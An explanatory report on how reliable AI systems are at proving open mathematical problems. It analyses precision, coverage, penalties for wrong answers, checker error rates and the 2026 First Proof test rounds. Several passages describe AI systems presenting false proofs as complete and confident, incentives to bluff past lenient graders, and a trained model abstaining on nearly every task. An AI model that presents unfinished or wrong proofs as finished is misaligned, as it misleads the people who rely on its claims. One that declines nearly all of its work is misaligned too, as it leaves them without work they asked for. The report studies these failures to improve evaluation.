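# Reliability of AI systems on open mathematical problems: precision, abstention and the checking of proofs

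## What it means to trust a proof when nobody knows the answer

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems built on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write proofs of mathematical statements that nobody had proved before. Some of these proofs are correct, but others read just as fluently and contain an error, often one that only a specialist would find. The reliability of such a system is the extent to which a mathematician can act on its claim to have proved something. This is easy to measure on textbook exercises, because their answers are known. An open problem is a mathematical question with no known answer or proof, so confidence in a claim to have solved one has to come from somewhere else.

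On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 350 AI-generated mathematical findings. Roberts writes in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that one of them stunned leading mathematicians. Some of the papers were later corrected or withdrawn.

False proofs of famous problems are much older than AI. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) recalls that anyone in the profession with a public email address receives a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. AI increases the number of false proofs, and Tao describes the spelling, grammar and formatting of AI-written proofs as close to flawless, so readers can no longer spot a bad proof by its appearance.

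### Written proofs and formal proofs

A proof is a chain of reasoning from accepted facts to a statement, in which each step follows from what came before. For example, two odd numbers always add up to an even number because they can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, and their sum, 2(a + b + 1), is even for any whole numbers a and b. Testing a million pairs would not prove this. Longer proofs use lemmas, which are smaller statements proved on the way to a larger theorem, and one false lemma can invalidate everything that depends on it. Mathematicians mostly publish written proofs, which use prose and formulas and skip steps that an expert reader can fill in. A formal proof skips no steps. Its author writes it in a programming language such as Lean, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step.

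Readers who accept a written proof rely on the care of the author and whoever checked it. Tao points out that the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on the author's reputation or diligence.

In an extreme case, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published roughly 17 million lines of Lean. He said in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* that a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. Lean's kernel checks the proof only against the statement as the file encodes it. This does not settle whether that statement says what mathematicians meant or whether the result is new, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress throughout *From Solvers to Research*, their survey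 of the field.

### What graders compare an answer with

The easiest way to test a system is to ask a question whose answer a program can compare with a stored one. Epoch AI's FrontierMath does this with several hundred unpublished expert-level problems. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that each answer is an integer or a symbolic expression, so nobody has to read the reasoning. The stored answer is the ground truth, meaning whatever the grader treats as settled.

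A correct final answer does not show that the proof is correct. A system can spot a pattern in small cases and extrapolate, or make two mistakes that cancel. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between correct answers and correct proofs. They took competition problems with known answers, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and had human judges check the reasoning. Most of the judges were former contestants at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the models had scored about equally on final answers. When the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its score and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%; only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof.

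Those percentages come from 2025 models on contest problems, so they are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The more durable finding is that models with equal answer scores had very different gaps, so subtracting a standard allowance for bad reasoning from a final-answer score doesn't work. When Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) later built a test of proof style in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, they counted a right answer only if a second check confirmed that each step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. The check was meant to remove incomplete and lucky solutions.

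On research questions, a bare answer can be even less useful. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on their own unpublished results. One of the ten questions in its first round is whether a certain inequality holds for all polynomials of a given kind, and another is whether every surface of a particular type can be smoothed. A coin toss would get either one right half the time, so a mathematician can learn something only from the argument.

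First Proof uses hidden-answer problems, which are research problems that their authors have solved but not published, so graders know the answer and AI systems cannot have seen it. Most of the first ten came from lemmas in larger unfinished works, and each had a human proof of roughly five pages or less. The organisers posted the answers in encrypted form before releasing them. An author's proof settles whether the statement is true, so graders can tell at once that any "proof" of the opposite is wrong. It also guarantees that a short proof exists.

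Having one correct proof is not enough to grade another. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a question may have several correct proofs or counterexamples, so a human expert must assess each response. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that, in the project's second round, one system solved a probability problem by a route that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. A grader who only compared the two texts would have marked it wrong.

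When a problem is open, nobody knows even whether the statement is true. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) gathers 82 open problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, none with a reference answer. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Solutions to such problems have to be checked without a known answer. A few open problems ask for an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to check by computer. Most ask for a proof of a general statement, and for these Adamczewski and Bloom accept only a formal proof, in Lean, of the conjecture or its negation. When neither method can be used, experts have to read the proposed solution.

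The correct answer to an open problem thus becomes known only after the attempt, if at all. For the Riemann hypothesis, confirmation took about a day. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics, ran Alpöge's code through several independent checkers and then certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Few claims will attract so much attention so quickly. Adamczewski and Bloom also allow that a conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case it can be neither proved nor disproved from them, and the best a system can do is return nothing.

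### What can come out of an attempt

The "system" in these tests is sometimes one model answering a single request. Often it is a harness, software that calls one or more AI models many times to plan, write, criticise and revise a proof. First Proof (2026) warns that the same model can perform very differently in different harnesses, so a record of reliability applies to the model and harness together, and not necessarily to the model alone.

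An attempt can end in a claimed proof, an honest partial result, or no answer. A claimed proof is one the system presents as complete. It is either correct or a false proof, meaning that it fails to establish the statement.

The line between a correct proof and a false one is not always sharp. Referees in First Proof's second round used four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and rejection. A proof needing only minor revisions still passed, since a few errors that an author can readily fix do not invalidate the argument. Major revisions meant a flaw that would take significant work to address. A mathematician might still value such an attempt for its idea, but it does not prove the theorem, and a system that presents it as finished makes a false claim.

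Partial results deserve some attention because they are close to false proofs. *OpenProblemBench* traces incomplete attempts to reliance on finitely many cases, a necessary lemma that remains unproved, or checks that share the mathematical error of the argument they are checking. An attempt with one unproved lemma can still be useful if the gap is stated openly, because it reduces a hard problem to a smaller one. Changing that one sentence to a false claim that the lemma follows "by standard arguments" could turn the same attempt into a false proof.

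Abstention has been the rarest outcome, at least among older models. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found that the model stated it could not solve the problem in only 114 of them, about 7%. All but five of those came from o3. Some newer systems do abstain. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, submitted nothing on five of the ten problems in First Proof's third round, in October 2026. That round scored a wrong answer below no answer. Of the five answers Siege did submit, three were correct.

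### Same number solved, different usefulness

An invented example shows why these outcomes need separate counts. Two systems, A and B, attempt the same ten problems. A submits ten claimed proofs, five of them correct. B submits five, all correct, and gives no answer on the rest. A ranking by problems solved would show a tie at five out of ten.

Suppose a mathematician needs two days to check one proof. She can't tell in advance which of A's proofs are sound, so she has to read all ten, and she spends twenty days to get five theorems, compared with ten days for B's five. If B has a long record of being right, she may decide to use its results before reading the proofs closely, which would be reckless with A.

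The difference grows when results depend on one another. Suppose her own theorem needs three lemmas, and she takes three of A's ten proofs at random without checking them. The chance that all three are correct is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or one in twelve. Any three of B's proofs would all be correct, but she could know that only from B's record elsewhere, and five correct proofs in a row would be a rather thin record.

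A could catch up if its proofs were easy to check. If it had written its ten proofs in Lean, using statements someone had already confirmed, the kernel would reject the five false ones with some computing time, and she would be left with what B gave her. The harm done by a false proof therefore depends on who or what has to find the error. For most research mathematics in written form, a human expert still has to do this, which takes time from other work.

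### The complaint about "garbage"

In the first round of First Proof, in February 2026, the organisers published ten lemmas and gave AI companies and everyone else a week to try them. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not directly involved, had not expected the systems to do so well. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he estimated that the models together had solved maybe eight of the ten. "But they also produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage," he added.

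Eight out of ten is the number of problems on which at least one system succeeded, at least in part. A mathematician with her own open problem can't see afterwards which system succeeded, so she has only the written proofs to go on. Litt also complained that errors were presented with full confidence and were sometimes deep inside a tedious calculation.

Litt's remark doesn't give an error rate for any one system, because he was giving an impression and pooled the output of everyone who took part. How often a system is right when it claims a proof has to be measured separately for each system, and the results vary widely. In the October 2026 round, the best entry answered nine of ten problems correctly, while every submission from an entry built on a freely downloadable model contained major errors. We also can't tell from the amount of bad output whether the systems could have withheld it.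 A system able to recognise and withhold its own doubtful proofs would have spared readers much of the garbage without losing any solved problems.

The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organisers of the first round had planned nothing more formal than a message board where mathematicians could discuss the solutions, and soon found that some were nearly impossible to vet. Who can check such a proof, how long it takes them and how often they get it wrong depend on people and tools as much as on the system that wrote it.

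## Precision, recall and the value of not answering

Litt praised the systems for how many problems they solved and complained about how much of their output was wrong. A fair test has to report the two separately.

### Four ratios

Suppose a system attempts N problems and presents C claimed proofs, of which K are correct. Suppose also that S of the N problems were solvable at all. Then:

- Coverage = C / N, the share of problems on which the system makes a claim.
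- Precision = K / C, the share of its claims that are correct.
- Yield = K / N, the correct proofs per problem attempted.
- Recall = K / S, the share of the solvable problems that it solved.

Yield equals coverage times precision. If a system claims nothing, C is zero, so its yield is zero and its precision is undefined.

On the ten problems of First Proof's third round, Siege submitted five answers, three of them correct. That is a coverage of 50%, a precision of 60% and a yield of 30%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra submitted solutions to all ten, and First Proof counted seven as correct. Its precision was therefore at least 70%, and higher if it openly presented some of the other three as partial. Siege had the lower precision even though it declined half the problems, but with so few problems the difference could easily be luck.

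Recall is hard to calculate because it requires knowing S. Every hidden-answer problem comes with its author's proof, so S equals N and recall equals yield. Among open problems, some may need ideas that nobody will have for decades, and a few may be impossible to settle from the usual axioms. S is then unknown, but it cannot exceed N, so yield (K/N) is a lower bound on recall (K/S).

A system's solve rate can be much lower than its recall. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem on their 68 Erdős problems. Astra solved two (3%) and the others solved none. Astra's recall was also 3% if a good enough system could have solved all 68 on that budget, but 25% if it could have solved only eight. When a company announces a solved problem without listing its other attempts, which Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator", readers don't even know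 how many problems the system tried.

### A price for being wrong

The hypothetical systems A and B solved the same number of problems, but A also submitted five false proofs. The simplest way to separate them is to give +1 for a correct proof, 0 for no proof and −λ for a false one, where λ (lambda) is a penalty that the grader chooses.

The penalty also determines when a system should speak up. Let p be the chance that its proof is correct. Submitting the proof then scores, on average,

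p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p).

Silence scores 0. Submitting is better when p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to

p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 0, any chance of being right justifies an answer. With λ = 1, the system should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. The required chance of being right rises to 75% at λ = 3 and 90% at λ = 9. System A would score 0 points at λ = 1 and −10 at λ = 3, while System B would score 5 at both.

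The right value of λ depends on what the reader does with the proof. Suppose a correct proof saves a mathematician ten working days, and reading any claimed proof takes two. A correct proof leaves her eight days ahead and a false one two days behind, so λ is 2/8, or 0.25, and she should want to see any proof with more than a 20% chance of being correct. Now suppose she builds on proofs without reading them, and a false one wastes sixty days. A correct one saves the full ten, so λ is 6 and the threshold rises to about 86%. A system that is worth using when she reads its proofs could therefore be dangerous when she doesn't.

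### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models set λ to zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps to explain why models state plausible falsehoods instead of admitting that they don't know. They prove that if a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. This is because abstaining always scores 0, while some answer has at least a small chance of scoring 1.

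"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares two hypothetical models, one that always signals its uncertainty correctly and one that is similar but guesses whenever it is unsure. The second scores higher on a right-or-wrong test. The paper also examines ten widely used benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric under which an honest "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

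This argument applies less directly to proofs, because nobody produces a correct ten-page proof by luck, whereas a blind guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a related distinction between multiple-choice tests, where random guessing always beats not answering, and free-form questions, where guessing helps only if the model has some signal about the answer.

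With proofs, however, a system can also score by submitting a false proof that the grader accepts. If the grader accepts a share f of false proofs, a system can expect f points from submitting a proof even when it assigns no probability to the proof being correct. At f = 10%, it can expect 0.1 points, while admitting failure scores zero. Kalai and colleagues mention in a table note that language models grade several of the benchmarks, so incorrect bluffs may sometimes pass. A penalty quickly removes this incentive. If each rejected proof loses one point (λ = 1), the same bluff would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points.

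This analysis concerns the best strategy for a given score and doesn't prove that the score caused any particular model's behaviour. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* notes that reforming a benchmark affects training only where developers also use it as training data.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the system in the question to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This follows from the penalty rule, where setting λ = t/(1 − t) puts the threshold at t. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) They concede that the ideal penalty might reflect the real harm of a mistake, but that harm varies too much with the problem and the user for this to be practical. An arbitrary threshold still works if the question includes it. Graders can then repeat the test at several thresholds and check whether the system withholds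 more answers and makes fewer errors as the threshold rises.

### The risk–coverage curve

The theory behind this predates language models by decades. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition with the version that assigns a loss to each error and a smaller loss to each rejection. In Chow's setting, a classifier sorts inputs into categories but may reject doubtful ones, and the best rule minimises the expected total loss. The penalty rule has the same form. Compared with a correct proof, silence loses 1 point and a false proof loses 1 + λ, so the system should stay silent when (1 − p)(1 + λ) is greater than 1, which gives the threshold derived above.

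*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes the full range of trade-offs between coverage and risk for a system that can decline to answer. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and risk is its average loss on those answers. If every error counts as 1, risk is 1 minus precision. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk, and plotting one against the other gives the risk–coverage curve.

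Suppose system A had ranked its ten proofs by confidence, and that, from most to least confident, the first three were correct, the fourth false, the fifth and sixth correct, and the last four false. A could then have stopped at any point in the list:

| A submits | Coverage | Precision | Yield | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 30% | 100% | 30% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
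| Top 6 | 60% | 83% | 50% | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| All 10 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 5 | 0 | −10 |

Withholding the last four proofs loses no theorems, because all four are false. Cutting from six proofs to three removes the remaining error but loses two theorems, which is worthwhile at λ = 3 and not at λ = 1.

The gain comes entirely from the ranking. If A's confidence were unrelated to correctness, withholding proofs would leave its precision at 50% on average and only reduce the yield. Chow's rule likewise relies on accurate estimates of the system's chance of being right, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule stops giving the best trade-off once those estimates contain errors. A penalty therefore helps little unless the proving system has some ability to judge its own proofs.

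*SelectiveNet* (2019) defines the best system on a risk-coverage curve as either the one with the lowest risk at a fixed coverage or the one with the highest coverage at a fixed risk. Applying either definition requires more than one point per system. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) allowed one attempt per question, so it gives only one point each for Siege and Astra and doesn't show what Astra's precision would have been on its five highest-confidence answers.

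### Training a model to abstain

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested whether a model trained with such a penalty learns which answers to withhold. It used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a tiny model by current standards, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Training used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn more reward. A correct number earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong or unreadable answer earned −λ.

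Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. At that accuracy, if a right answer earns one point, answering every problem breaks even when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34 points. With a quarter of that penalty, the trained model abstained on 1% of problems in one run and 3% in another, compared with 2% before training. With four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99%.

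The second result is that the model did not learn to discriminate between problems. Four times 2.34 is about 9.4, which by the formula puts the threshold near 90%, so the model should have kept answering the problems that it almost always solved. Instead, it learned one policy for all problems and abstained even on those that the untrained model had solved in eight tries out of eight. This was 100 training steps on a very small model, so it is little evidence of what a large laboratory could achieve, but it does show that setting the penalty correctly doesn't guarantee that a model will learn when to abstain.

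Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too often. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ and abstaining earns a, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being correct exceeds (a + λ)/(1 + λ). In one experiment in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a model earned 1 for passing a task's tests, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for failing, so an attempt was worthwhile whenever its chance of passing was above 10%. The trained model abstained on 97.5% of tasks, passed 1.5% and gave wrong answers on 1%, so two in five of its attempts were wrong.

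A more careful design gives credit for abstention only when the agent has a good reason. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on life-science research, including whether they can form a hypothesis from a file of evidence. An agent that justifies not proposing one receives partial credit for its use of evidence and its reasoning. The paper reports how often each agent commits to a hypothesis separately from how good its hypotheses are, much as this report separates coverage from precision.

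For proofs, a referee could give some credit to an attempt that reduces the problem to one clearly stated unproved lemma, provided the reduction is sound. Rewarding the bare statement "I can't solve this" is harder. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a model for abstaining on questions that have no answer, adds a further 0.7 if it correctly identifies what information is missing, and deducts a point for "I don't know" on an answerable question. This works because the designers know which questions are answerable. Nobody knows that about an open problem, so nobody can say whether the system gave up too soon. The *Abstain-R1* scheme also gives 0 for a wrong answer to an answerable question, so on those questions a wild guess scores better than abstaining, which is the incentive that a penalty on errors should remove.

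### Answering only the easy problems

One objection to judging systems by precision is that a system can keep its precision high by attempting only easy problems. At the extreme, as El-Yaniv and Wiener point out, a system can trivially achieve zero risk by rejecting every input.

Suppose a test has 20 routine problems and 80 hard ones. One system answers only the routine problems and gets 19 right, for a precision of 95% and a yield of 19%. Another answers everything and gets the same 19 routine problems right, plus 20 of the hard ones, so its precision and yield are both 39%. The second system has much lower precision even though it solved 20 more problems.

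Answering cautiously is not dishonest, and a mathematician with routine lemmas to prove might well prefer the cautious system. But precision depends on the kind of problem as well as the system. The cautious system made no claims on hard problems, so its 95% record is not evidence of how reliable it would be on them.

Testers can limit how much a system raises its precision by answering only easy problems if they fix the list of problems in advance and report coverage and yield next to precision. They can also leave out the easy problems. Bloom chose the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. However, choosing only hard problems leaves very few successes from which to estimate anything.

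### What a check leaves behind

A system, or its user, can also put a check between writing a proof and trusting it. The checker might be an expert or an AI checker, a language model that judges written proofs. Neither is perfect, and how much a passed check is worth depends on three numbers:

- b, the base rate, meaning the share of candidate proofs that are correct before the check;
- s, the true-accept rate, meaning the share of correct proofs that the checker passes;
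- f, the false-accept rate, meaning the share of false proofs that it passes.

Out of all candidates, a share b × s are correct and pass, and a share (1 − b) × f are false and pass. Hence

precision after the check = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f).

Suppose a system writes 1,000 candidate proofs of hard problems and 50 are correct, a base rate of 5%. A checker accepts 90% of the correct proofs (45) and 10% of the 950 false ones (95), so it judges 90% of all the proofs correctly. Yet only 45 of the 140 proofs it accepts are correct, a precision of 32%. If its false-accept rate falls to 1%, it accepts about 9.5 false proofs and precision rises to 83%.

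| Base rate | Precision at a 10% false-accept rate | Precision at a 1% false-accept rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

The true-accept rate is 90% throughout. A developer who tests a checker on equal numbers of correct and false proofs will see the results in the bottom row, but a mathematician who uses it on long-shot attempts at open problems will get results closer to the top row. To reach 95% precision when only 5% of the proofs are correct, the checker would have to accept no more than about one in every 400 false proofs.

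A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a proof must pass two independent checkers, each of which accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of false ones. Together they would pass 81% of correct proofs and 1% of false ones. At the 5% base rate, that gives a precision of 81%. If both checkers overlook the same errors, the second adds almost nothing. The formula shows only how good checkers have to be; measurements of real ones come later.

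### Many attempts, one success

Pooling the output of several systems, or of many attempts by one system, makes the results look much better than they are for a user who has to read the proofs. In First Proof's third round, each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, so the pooled count is ten out of ten. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* lists 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 correct answers for the five systems, or 23 in all. Siege left five problems blank, so the systems submitted at most 45 answers, and up to 22 of those were not correct. In the second round, seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one of four systems, which Jiang and colleagues similarly warn is "not a 70% score for any one system".

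Repeated attempts by a single system work the same way. If each attempt at a problem has an independent chance p of being correct, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 10% and k = 20, that is 88%. On average, only two of the twenty proofs are correct, so precision is still 10%. A report of "88% solved" would be accurate, but the user would still have to find the correct proofs among the false ones.

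The longer a system works on a problem it cannot solve, the more likely it is to end up with a wrong proof that has passed its own check. If the checker passes 1% of false proofs, the chance that it passes at least one of 100 independent false proofs is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Attempts by the same model tend to resemble each other, so the figure will differ in practice, but a harness that keeps trying until something passes needs a much stricter checker than one that tries once.

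### How much ten problems can show

Tests of research-level proofs are small because each one takes expert time to write and grade. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions measured on few trials, gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate. For K successes in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from

For K successes in n trials, the Wilson score interval runs from (K + z²/2)/(n + z²) − w to (K + z²/2)/(n + z²) + w, where w = z/(n + z²) × √(K(n − K)/n + z²/4) and z is the standard normal quantile for the chosen confidence level.

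Astra's 7 out of 10 gives an interval of about 40% to 89%. The best entry, the academic harness ProofCouncil, scored 9 out of 10, which gives an interval of 60% to 98%, overlapping heavily with Astra's. Because both systems faced the same ten problems, it is fairer to compare them on the problems that only one of them solved. In the best case for ProofCouncil, it solved all seven of Astra's problems and two more. If the systems were equally good, two such problems would both go to the same system half the time by chance, so this is little evidence that ProofCouncil is better.

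Precision is even less certain when a system abstains, because only the answers it gives count as trials. Siege's three correct answers out of five are compatible with a true precision anywhere from 23% to 88%. For the invented system B, five correct proofs out of five give a lower limit of only 57%. A system would need 73 correct proofs in a row to raise the lower limit to 95%.

These intervals also slightly understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the problems were drawn at random from a larger population. The organisers choose the problems, and a mathematician's own problem may be quite unlike any of the ten. Combining rounds would give a larger sample, but Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling First Proof's second and third rounds into one success rate because both the problems and the scoring changed between them.

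## Tests on research problems whose solutions were kept secret

Calculating these ratios for real systems requires judging every output, including the failures. First Proof comes closest to doing this for research mathematics. It ran three batches of ten problems whose solutions were kept secret, in February, June and October 2026, with different rules each time.

### February: open to anyone, with no official grades

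Eleven mathematicians set the first batch, each contributing at most one problem. Abouzaid and colleagues tried about 20 research questions on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro before settling on ten. They excluded questions that the models couldn't restate in their own words, and questions for which a model found an existing answer that the authors hadn't known about. They wanted to find the boundary between what the models could and couldn't solve, but their criteria allowed questions that a model had answered correctly.

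According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the organisers found that AI models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. Counting one proof per problem, that is a precision of 20%. This may overstate the models' performance, because a nearly identical proof of the ninth problem already existed. A sketch of a proof for the first problem had also leaked through an archived page from the website of the problem's author, Martin Hairer, but the models still failed to fill in the gaps.

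Anyone could try the problems from 5 to 13 February, but the organisers issued no grades and didn't verify how much humans had helped. The public results therefore depend on informal discussion and on what the entrants said about their own work.

OpenAI spent the week querying a model it was still training, with feedback from human experts, and posted its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six of the ten had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the company's list grew from five problems (4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) to six with the addition of problem 2. However, Scientific American's account of the first announcement already gives the number as six, so OpenAI may instead have dropped problem 2 later.

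If five of the six proofs are sound, OpenAI was right about 83% of the proofs it endorsed and solved at least half of the problems. But experts helped the company decide which proofs to endorse, so the 83% would measure the combined reliability of the model and the experts. A mathematician using the model alone would also receive the other four proofs, without expert advice on which ones to doubt.

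### June: thirty referees

For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues asked for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a human proof of at most eight pages. This time they also screened for difficulty. Contributors tried their problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit and under terms that stopped the companies from retaining the questions. Two problems were dropped at this stage because a model immediately reduced one to a published result and found a reference for the other from which the answer followed quickly. The models solved none of the ten problems that made up the test.

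First Proof ran every system on its own cloud servers, which made it possible to verify the prompts and rule out human help along the way. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems and could write up to 12 pages per solution. Only systems that used publicly available models could enter. The four entrants were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university harnesses: ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University), the UCLA Moonshot Harness, and Princeton's Momus. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

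Thirty specialists met at Harvard to grade the solutions, which carried animal names so that referees couldn't tell which system had written them. Two or three referees read each submission, and an editorial board settled on one of the four grades. Minor revisions counted as a pass. Referees who were unsure whether a flaw called for minor or major revisions had to ask whether a mathematician in the field could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof had to receive a grade of minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations.

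Nature describes this as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The board's verdicts were:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
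| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 |
| All four | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | 17 of 39 |

Technical faults hurt two systems. ProofCouncil submitted nothing on problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until the harness ran out of time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself produced an essentially flawless proof of that problem, and Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would have done the same. The Momus team reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four of Momus's calls to the model, so its one pass in ten may understate what it can do.

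Other accounts give ProofCouncil a slightly higher score. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* puts it at six or seven because some answers were borderline under a "somewhat murky" threshold. First Proof later said that ProofCouncil's score had risen by two to nine in October, which implies a score of seven in June. The seventh problem might be the missing problem 6, but the board's verdicts support a score of only six.

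### How precise the June systems were

Treating all 39 submissions as claimed proofs gives a pooled precision of 17/39, or 44%. Five of them, however, openly admitted to being partial: one each from ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness, and three from Momus. Without those five, precision is 17/34, or 50%. The gap between the systems also changes:

| System | Claimed proofs | Passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
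| ProofCouncil | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| UCLA harness | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Momus | 7 | 1 | 14% |

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was the only system that never reported that its result was partial. But OpenAI supplied its prompt, which included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", so the test doesn't show how often the model would report failure if a user invited it to.

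Deciding what counts as a claim takes some judgement. Momus's attempt at problem 9 opens with a statement that it is partial, but much of the rest reads as if it were complete. The harness also inserted disclaimers into some outputs when its calls failed, so the malfunction may partly explain why Momus appeared honest.

ProofCouncil's solution to problem 3 passed even though it was incomplete. The problem is to find the probabilities p for which an inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. ProofCouncil showed that the inequality can fail for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved that it always holds for two families of smaller values, 1/k and 2/k, where k is a whole number. That leaves most values below 1/3 undecided. The human authors' own proof is also partial, covering values of p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The referees passed ProofCouncil's solution because they judged its mathematics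 correct and partly new. If a pass required a complete answer, the pooled count would fall from 17 to 16.

A pass also doesn't mean that a proof is free of errors. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* lists each referee's recommendation. For nine of the 17 passing submissions, at least one referee asked for a mathematical correction, as opposed to better citations. Eight of the 39 submissions, or 21%, passed without any such request. The 44% pass rate is a reasonable figure for an expert, who can correct the proof herself as she reads it, but the 21% is more relevant to someone who wants to use the proof exactly as written.

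The referees rarely disagreed about whether a submission should pass. If the first two grades count as a pass, then by my count they split in only one of 39 cases, the UCLA harness's solution to problem 7, for which one of three referees recommended major revisions. This suggests that the pass mark was fairly clear in practice, but all the referees of a proof could still have overlooked the same error.

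The 39 submissions are also much less informative than 39 independent trials would be. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on exactly the same five problems, and ProofCouncil passed on four of those five and never submitted the other. This overlap is unsurprising because all three used the same OpenAI model. Two of them also failed in the same way on problem 3, where the UCLA harness and ChatGPT relied on a similar pair of lemmas that their cited sources did not contain. Agreement between two such systems is therefore weaker evidence that a proof is correct than agreement between independent systems would be.

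### Which problems the systems solved

Seven of the June problems were each solved by at least one system. The best verdict on problems 8 and 10 was major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on problem 4.

Before the test, the authors recorded how hard they thought their problems were. The time humans had needed was a poor predictor of which problems the systems could solve. Problem 6, about lattices built from trees, had taken its two authors four to five months of serious effort, and two systems solved it essentially flawlessly. Problem 5, on random processes, had taken four to five weeks, and ProofCouncil found a new proof of it. No system solved problem 4, which had taken the geometer Larry Guth about two weeks at a third of his working time, or problem 10, which its author expected a strong graduate student to finish in two or three weeks.

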